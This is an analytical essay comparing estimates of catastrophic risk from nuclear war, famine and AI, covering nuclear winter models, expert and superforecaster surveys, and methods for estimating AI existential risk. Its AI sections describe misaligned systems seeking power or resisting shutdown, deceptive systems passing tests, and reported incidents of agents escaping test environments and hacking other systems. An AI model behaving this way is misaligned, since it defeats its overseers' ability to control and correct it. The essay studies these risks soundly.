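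On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). The wider Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but in May its review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

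### Famine after a nuclear war

In a nuclear war, hunger could kill many more people than the explosions. The weapons would set cities on fire, and large fires could push soot into the stratosphere, where rain would not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail even in countries far from the war. Researchers call this nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

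Xia and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to study six possible amounts of soot. The table shows three of them.

| War | Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Fall in crop calories | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 5 | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 | 47 | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
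| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Even in the largest nuclear war, the explosions would kill less than 5% of humanity. Whether the death toll passed 10% would therefore depend mostly on hunger and on how well societies kept functioning.

The famine estimates assume that countries stop trading food, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to survive and gives everyone else nothing. If countries shared food equally, wasted none at home and fed people all the crops now grown for livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Such cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war. China's famine of 1959–1961 shows that millions can starve even when there is enough food to keep everyone alive.

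Scientists also disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Reisner and colleagues expect less soot, and less of it to spread, so the effects would be milder. The effects depend on how much material in a modern city would burn, and on whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm strong enough to carry soot into the stratosphere. The Hiroshima bomb caused a firestorm, but the Nagasaki bomb did not.

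Recent wildfires in Canada and Australia sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further. This supports one step in the theory of nuclear winter. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the table, and forests burn differently from cities.

The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own. It found uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the famine, which add up along the way and are greatest for the fires and for how people would respond. The committee also thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. Some earlier studies had assumed full use. For future research, the committee proposed studying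 a war of 2,000 warheads between major powers and a regional war of 150, both much smaller than the largest wars in the table.

The review did not settle the dispute, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. Luisa Rodriguez estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. She took the main climate studies at face value, so doubts about them would lower her figure.

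### Estimating the risk

The chance that a great power war leads to a nuclear catastrophe is the product of three factors:

risk = chance of great power war × chance of nuclear use, given war × chance that at least 10% of humanity dies, given nuclear use

The last factor measures severity. The table gives an example for the next 25 years. 80,000 Hours considers 10% to 50% a reasonable range for the chance of great power war in the coming decades. The values for the other two factors are only illustrations, because nuclear-armed great powers have never fought a large-scale war against each other.

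| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Great power war | 10% | 50% |
| Nuclear use, given war | 10% | 50% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies, given use | 5% | 40% |
| Risk over 25 years | 0.05% | 10% |
| Average risk per year | 0.002% | 0.42% |

The high estimate is 200 times the low one, although no single factor varies more than eightfold. Both extremes are unlikely because each requires all three factors to be at the same end of their ranges. Using the geometric mean of each pair of low and high values (the square root of their product) gives 0.7% over 25 years, or about 0.03% a year.

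"War" has to mean the same thing in the first two factors. Counting every border clash between great powers as a war raises the estimated chance of war but lowers the chance that a given war turns nuclear. Multiplying the chance of any clash by the chance that an all-out war turns nuclear would overstate the risk.

The formula also leaves out nuclear wars that do not begin between great powers, such as one between India and Pakistan or between North Korea and the United States. The full risk of nuclear catastrophe is therefore higher than the formula gives.

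### What experts and forecasters think

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk. They recruited 110 specialists with at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. They also recruited 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. After interviewing a few senior experts to find the main points of disagreement, they ran two surveys in 2024, one on possible causes of nuclear catastrophe and one on policies to prevent it. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

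The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

| Group | People | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The expert median works out at about 0.25% a year and the superforecaster median at about 0.05%. Both use a threshold of 10 million deaths, which is about 0.12% of humanity, so they are not estimates of the risk at the 1% level.

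Participants who gave high forecasts pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low forecasts pointed out that no one has launched a nuclear attack since 1945 and argued that most leaders are rational enough to avoid one. Some also thought that killing 10 million people would require attacks on major cities, which they considered unlikely.

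Williams and colleagues then asked experts and superforecasters how likely certain events were by 2030, and how much each would change the forecast for 2045. The table gives the median answers, with experts first. "Fighting" means conflict that kills more than 500 people in a calendar year.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk of nuclear catastrophe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% / 1.8% | 3.1 / 2.8 |
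| China invades Taiwan | 25% / 19% | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% / 6.5% | 1.4 / 1.0 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% / 30% | 1.5 / 1.2 |

Even if Russia and the United States fought each other, the experts' median forecasts imply only about a 15% chance of nuclear catastrophe, and the superforecasters' imply 3%. Summits between rivals did not change the median forecast, which suggests participants would have put little weight on the Shenzhen meeting. They thought practical measures would help more. The typical expert thought a secure emergency communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, but gave it only a 15% chance of going ahead.

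In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, had asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2050. The median expert gave this a 3.4% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1.8%. Those figures average about 0.12% and 0.06% a year, two to four times the middle estimate from the formula.

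The superforecasters' answers in the two studies are hard to reconcile, because they gave a higher chance of a catastrophe killing hundreds of millions by 2050 than of one killing 10 million by 2045. The later survey had different participants and covered a slightly shorter period, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. Such forecasts may be useful for judging whether the risk is closer to 0.1% or 10%, but not for distinguishing 1% from 2%.

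Their accuracy is also hard to check. Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. In a 2005 survey, the median security expert gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but the forecast also implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

### Fewer wars or worse ones?

Even if nuclear deterrence helps explain the long peace, it may not have reduced the total risk. 80,000 Hours accepts that technology may have made great power wars less likely but more deadly, and that the overall effect is unclear. Expected deaths fall only if the probability of war falls by a larger factor than the deaths per war rise.

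Suppose that a great power war without nuclear weapons would kill 20 million people on average, and a nuclear war would kill 1 billion. If deterrence makes great power wars five times rarer, it saves lives on average as long as the average war kills fewer than 100 million people, which means the chance of a war turning nuclear must be below about 8%. If deterrence only halves the number of wars, that chance must be below about 2%. Clare's lasting-peace hypothesis assumed a fivefold drop, but nuclear weapons may be responsible for only part of it.

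Nuclear weapons could reduce the risk of a catastrophe at the 1% level, by deterring great power wars, while raising the risk at the 10% level. A great power war without nuclear weapons would probably stay well below the 10% level, as the world wars did, but a nuclear war could pass it.

More years of peace will add evidence slowly. Under Clare's two hypotheses, each further decade without a great power war raises the odds in favour of lasting peace by about 18%. But peace alone cannot show whether deterrence, trade or something else prevented war, and it provides no evidence about how many people a nuclear war would kill.

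Comparing rivals with and without nuclear weapons would be a more direct test. India and Pakistan fought large wars in 1965 and 1971, and only smaller ones after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, but SIPRI notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. This history fits the idea that deterrence keeps wars small, though the 2025 attack also shows that nuclear-armed states will take serious risks. A comparison across many countries would have to account for states with dangerous enemies being more likely to build nuclear weapons.

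Government archives could also show how often leaders came close to ordering a nuclear attack. If they often did, the long peace would look more like luck. Better measurements of soot from city fires and more realistic war scenarios would narrow the range of estimates for how severe a nuclear war would be, but governments keep their war plans secret.

The evidence does not yet show whether nuclear weapons have raised or lowered expected deaths from war, but it does justify including them in the baseline at the 10% level. The formula and the 2022 forecasts suggest a nuclear risk of roughly 0.03% to 0.12% a year, compared with 0.05% to 0.1% for all social causes in the historical record. Adding the two ranges could overstate the total, because some of the older causes have probably weakened. A reasonable range for the combined baseline is 0.05% to 0.2% a year, or about 5% to 18% over a century.

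## How the risk from AI is estimated without a historical record

AI has not yet killed 0.1% of humanity, so researchers cannot calculate a yearly rate from past cases, as Steinhardt did for wars and famines. Instead, they look for comparable events, reason from the causes of earlier disasters, divide the path to disaster into steps, or ask AI researchers what they expect. The estimates differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero.

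### The main fears

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing out its goals, and it may learn to score well in ways they did not want. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A program that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points.

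That mistake is harmless in a game but could be dangerous in a far more capable system acting in the real world. Whatever its goal, such a system could usually achieve more with extra money, computers and influence, and would achieve little if people switched it off. It might therefore resist control even if it had no hostility to people. Researchers call a system misaligned if it acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

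An AI that does exactly what its user wants is also dangerous if the user wants to kill people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons in this kind of misuse.

People could also lose influence gradually. Companies and governments may hand decisions to AI because it can make them faster and at lower cost, until nobody has the knowledge or power to take them back. Or the few people who control the best systems may stop needing anyone else's cooperation. Either outcome could be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, but estimates of the chance of extinction leave both out because neither has to involve many deaths.

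### Reference classes

Forecasters facing a new question often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and then adjust for the differences. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff, collects reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most kinds of task. The table shows the estimated chance of human extinction within 50 years based on each class.

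| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinctions (none so far) | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with serious defects | Almost 0–59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
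| Other possible extinction threats | Estimated odds for asteroids, biological attacks and others | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest, and choices within a class can matter almost as much. About half of all large animal species died out after humans reached their part of the world, so the species class suggests a 50% risk if humans are the only case counted. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other great apes, so averaging over all eight great ape species gives 6%. Averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

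The primate figure seems too low for this purpose, because the worry is about AI more capable than people, and most primates have no comparable advantage over the species around them. But 50% is also hard to defend, because people design AI systems and can test them before use, which mammoths could not do with the humans who hunted them.

For inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a formula for something that has not happened in n trials:

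P = 1/(2n + 2)

The formula assumes a 50% chance before any trials. Freitas-Groff identified ten broad categories of past invention that might have seemed to threaten extinction, which gives a 1/22, or 4.5%, chance of extinction within ten years of the next such invention. Counting the same history as about 90 separate inventions gives 0.5%. He treats such figures as upper bounds, since they ignore everything else known about how hard humans are to wipe out. But the estimates are also biased downward, because only survivors can keep such a record.

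Estimates based on other extinction threats do account for that difficulty. But Freitas-Groff points out that AI could pursue a goal, which makes it more likely to kill everyone than an accident is. These estimates are therefore probably too low for AI.

The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean across the classes is 3.75%, while the geometric mean, which is much more sensitive to very small values, is 0.03%. As with Grilo's war curves, the arithmetic mean is the better choice, with each class weighted by its credibility. The result then depends mostly on how much weight the human example gets. Freitas-Groff's range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

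He also estimates that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people, and suggests that the total existential risk lies between this range and the one for extinction. That doesn't follow, because a share of resources is not a probability of disaster. Governments already control a large share of the world's resources and haven't ruined humanity's future.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing reference classes that support its view. Freitas-Groff replies that comparing the classes at least shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low estimate. Among the classes he collects, the strongest case for a high risk is what humans have done to other animals.

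### Does AI resemble earlier causes of catastrophe?

Steinhardt looked for features common to past catastrophes, including animal extinctions as well as human disasters. He reasons that a cause of worldwide harm must either start out very large, like a change in climate, or have some way to grow. Diseases and invasive species grow by copying themselves, and do the most damage when their victims have no defences. Armies and groups of hunters succeed by coordinating.

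AI could combine these features. A program can copy itself, and further training can adapt it to new conditions. According to Steinhardt, humans evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150, but developers might train AI systems to cooperate in groups of any size.

His historical estimate of 5% plus the 10 percentage points he expects from AI gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. That is about 0.65% a year, compared with 0.2% without AI. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* presents the 10 points as his personal expectation and leaves their justification to a later post. AI's resemblance to past causes explains why he expects an increase, but it is equally consistent with an increase of 2 or 30 points.

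The argument also works backwards from disasters to their causes. Estimating the risk requires knowing how often things that copy themselves, adapt or coordinate cause disasters, and most do not. Companies coordinate thousands of people, and computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, without killing millions. Steinhardt himself explains that most predators and diseases don't wipe out their victims because prey evolve defences, and a predator or disease that kills too many victims runs out of food or hosts.

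He finds that a newcomer is more dangerous to a species if it does not rely on that species to survive. By that test, AI is less dangerous today than his comparison suggests, because people make its chips, run its power stations and repair its data centres. An AI system that killed a tenth of humanity might destroy what it needs to keep running. This protection would disappear if machines could do that work. It also would not stop a system that failed to foresee the consequences, or a person who used AI to make a weapon.

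The argument has more support at the 10% level than at lower ones, because the two great plagues that reached that level spread by copying themselves. Steinhardt accepts that no earlier technology has directly caused a catastrophe on the scale he considers, and that AI could help to prevent famines. But few earlier technologies could copy themselves and coordinate, so their record is only partly reassuring. It is reasonable to conclude that AI is riskier than a typical invention, but estimating how much riskier requires other evidence.

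### Multiplying the steps to disaster

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one path to catastrophe into six steps. He estimated the probability that each would happen by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that can plan and act becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
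| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower practically all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, and reviewers who used the same steps reached different probabilities, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*.

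Dividing the problem into steps shows where people disagree. Two people might both expect highly capable AI, for example, but disagree about how hard it will be to align. However, small differences in the estimates for each step compound, and nobody can reliably tell a 70% chance from an 80% chance for events like these. If each of six steps has a 90% chance, the product is 53%. At 80% each, it is 26%, and at 70%, it is 12%.

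Multiplying the chances of each step can also give too low a result if people forget that the steps are related. Suppose AI is either hard or easy to control, with equal odds. If it is hard, each of six steps has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 30% chance. The true chance of all six is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.3^6, or about 27%. But someone who gives every step the average chance of 60% gets 0.6^6, or about 5%. Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control and should raise the estimate for the next. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this and related errors the multiple-stage fallacy.

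Carlsmith's method avoids the error in principle, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it is hard to imagine a world in which four unlikely things have already occurred and then judge the fifth. A detailed story can also make the estimate too high by making each step seem more plausible than it is. Steinhardt distrusts stories as forecasts for this reason. Carlsmith's chain also covers only misaligned AI that seeks power, so even an accurate estimate would leave out misuse and many forms of gradual disempowerment.

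In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates objects to giving each step a single number when the uncertainty may span several orders of magnitude. Multiplying ranges instead produces many possible levels of risk, most of them low and a few very high. His best estimate is a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But the typical value can be far below the average, as it was for Grilo's curves, and the average is the better guide to the overall risk.

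Newer models still lack good estimates for their inputs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out a model with four probabilities, but reports that no known study has asked experts to estimate them.

### What AI researchers say

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some of them gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a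 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The wording affected the answers. Respondents who were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI gave a higher median probability, 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The group's answers were therefore inconsistent, although no individual's necessarily were, because different respondents answered the two questions.

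Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, but they are almost 70 years apart.

Worried people may also have been more willing to take part in the survey. Katja Grace, who led it, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15% of the people contacted responded. The invitation did not mention risk, and AI Impacts paid respondents so that people with little interest in the subject would also answer. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

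This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result. It also means a person can arrive at 5% without much thought. Some respondents may choose 5% for anything that seems unlikely but possible, even if a more careful answer would be 0.1%. Grace herself regards the figures as rough guesses, useful mainly for disproving the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics object to the survey's vague scenarios and to its being funded by people concerned about AI risk. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so her group has little reason to please its funders. The vagueness is a more serious problem, because respondents may have had very different kinds of "disempowerment" in mind.

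The choice of people to ask can affect the estimate more than any of this. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave an average of 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and their question was worded slightly differently.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reject asking researchers for probabilities, which they think hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. In summer 2024, they asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The final data include 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

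The two surveys are consistent. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The categories also separate related fears, with another 4% naming alignment and control and 1% naming disempowerment. The 3% is therefore evidence of researchers' priorities rather than of how likely they think extinction is.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning those ideas may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to learn them.

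In the newest large study, Saeri and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, and could see one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further measures. The figure for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, was 21.5%.

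These numbers refer to much smaller events than the 5% for extinction does. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to society. A million deaths is about 0.012% of humanity, one-eightieth of the 1% level. A single hurricane can cause 100 billion dollars of damage.

The 24 risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%, so with overlap the total must be lower.

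Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, says in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that such risks would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. This is a fair comparison of how cautious society is in other fields, but engineers can base estimates for a reactor or an aircraft partly on tested parts and past failures, whereas the AI figures are averages of opinions.

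### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of existential risk from AI are worse than useless for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecast deserves attention only if there are good reasons behind it. As an example, they ask whether anyone would take them seriously if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

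They instead treat AI like electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but a hospital still has to test a product, train its staff and change its routines. Factories took almost 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and work processes around it.

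Concerns about safety slow adoption further. One AI tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep people in charge of important decisions, and to give AI more responsibility only after it has done well in less important work. They therefore think a system that took its instructions too literally would fail long before anyone gave it control of something dangerous.

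They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. The distinction is useful, but ignoring a speculative risk can still be dangerous. The 2% chance was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid, and a higher chance would have justified preparing to deflect it.

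Gradual testing protects well against clumsy systems but less well against deceptive ones, because a system that behaved well only during tests could pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings. Whether that will be enough is one of the main points in dispute.

Slow adoption also does little to prevent misuse, because criminals can use AI without a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on defences outside the AI system, such as email filters against fraud and checks on orders for materials that could be used to make biological weapons. They exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out some of the uses most relevant to mass death.

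*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts the comparison between AI and earlier technologies but draws a more pessimistic conclusion from it. Farming increased the food supply, but for thousands of years most farmers had worse health than hunter-gatherers. Industrial towns brought pollution, disease and dangerous work long before most of their residents were better off. According to the essay, technologies that change production or coordination tend to benefit powerful people first. Vaccines and sanitation are exceptions, because they helped people directly.

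The author admits that this is a very small sample, and chose the two main examples because they suggested the argument. ChatGPT supplied a longer list in answer to a leading question. The examples also concern a different kind of harm. Farming made lives worse over many generations while the population grew, but it did not kill 1% of humanity within a decade. The essay is therefore a good answer to anyone who expects a normal technology to benefit most people from the start, but it provides little evidence about sudden catastrophe.

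### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that nobody had observed any of the developments that would make AI an existential threat. AI had not shown sustained self-improvement, he wrote, and human researchers had made every major advance in its design. He also saw signs of diminishing returns, because spending was rising faster than scores on a standard test.

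Events have since weakened that case. Among the few tasks that researchers in the 2023 survey did not expect AI to manage within ten years was solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. AI is also getting better at AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight research tasks. This is a step toward the unaided self-improvement that El Louadi had in mind, but it falls short of that because a coding agent ran the experiments.

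Some forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they once did. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a much later median date, around 2050, for a broader milestone: AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

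Faster AI progress makes the first two steps in Carlsmith's chain more likely. Setting both to 100% would raise his original estimate from 5% to about 10%. The remaining steps still depend on whether people can align and control the systems they build. Faster progress may make that harder by leaving less time for safety research, and adjusting only the first two steps leaves out this effect.

Recent incidents provide more direct evidence about control. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

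These incidents happened while the systems were still in testing, which counts against the idea that danger comes mainly from using AI in the wider world. They do not show that AI could defeat a determined effort to stop it. In response, OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, which fits the normal-technology view that early failures lead to better safeguards.

The less likely the incidents would be if AI were going to remain controllable, the more they should raise an estimate of the risk. If someone starts with a 5% chance of a catastrophic loss of control and thinks such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for one, the odds double and the chance rises to about 9.5%. If they think the incidents are equally likely either way, their estimate stays at 5%. Incidents that continued despite stronger containment would be harder to explain as ordinary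 early failures.

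## Putting social and AI risks on one scale

Comparing a rate of wars and famines with an opinion about AI only makes sense if both refer to the same severity over the same period. Let B be the chance of a social catastrophe of a given size in that period, and A the chance of one caused by AI. If neither affects the other, the chance of avoiding both is (1 - B)(1 - A), so the chance of at least one is

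1 - (1 - B)(1 - A)

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt uses history to estimate a 5% chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. Adding his 10 percentage points for AI gives 15%. If 10% is instead the chance that AI alone causes such a catastrophe, the total is 14.5%, because both catastrophes could happen and simple addition would count that case twice.

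The two risks are not fully independent, since AI could help start a war and a war could speed up the development of dangerous AI. But treating them as independent can cause only a limited error, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the larger of the two chances or higher than their sum. Here, that means it is between 10% and 15%.

Earlier sections give values for B, but values for A have to come from judgement. The most useful studies asked the same people about AI, nuclear war and other dangers in the same terms.

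### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other threats. The organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would help the two groups converge. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote up their reasons and revised their answers. The institute offered prizes for good write-ups.

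The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

For questions about dates after 2030, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, a method known as reciprocal scoring. Ordinary scoring would not work because nobody could receive a prize after human extinction, and 2100 is too far off.

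The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI forecasts come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The others come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
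|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The experts thought AI was the more likely cause of either outcome. Their estimates for the two risks are harder to compare, because about 30 AI experts judged AI and 13 nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons. Specialists may overrate the danger they study, although experts from other fields also put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 8%.

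Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives roughly the probability it assigned to a catastrophe going on to kill nearly everyone. For nuclear weapons, this is about 2% among superforecasters and 7% among experts. For AI, it is 18% and 25%. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors in remote places, whereas an AI might hunt them down. Sceptics in the tournament replied that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort this would take.

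The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters add up to about 8%, and their median for any cause is 9%. That leaves only about one percentage point for everything else, including famine and non-nuclear war.

### Why months of argument changed few minds

The two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as they had at the start. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that they gave similar answers on subjects with good data, such as global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened.

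In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and that this is easier when nobody expects to be proved wrong soon. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

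The format also hindered the discussion. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, complained that the organisers had spread it over 59 questions instead of devoting most of the time to a few central disagreements about AI. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he met nobody with much expertise in machine learning. Another participant waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by the time the replies came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

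The groups also differed in ways that had little to do with expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that their answers were influenced by a general outlook as well as by the arguments about each danger.

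The most worrying result is that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the institute asked for odds ("1 in...") instead of percentages in a parallel survey. The effect is probably much smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

### Which group to believe

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. If people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at predicting events, this is a reason to favour the low estimates. But superforecasters did better mainly at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group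 whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

Events have not settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions with known answers and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

The superforecasters did worse on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters again underestimated progress more than AI experts did over the following period.

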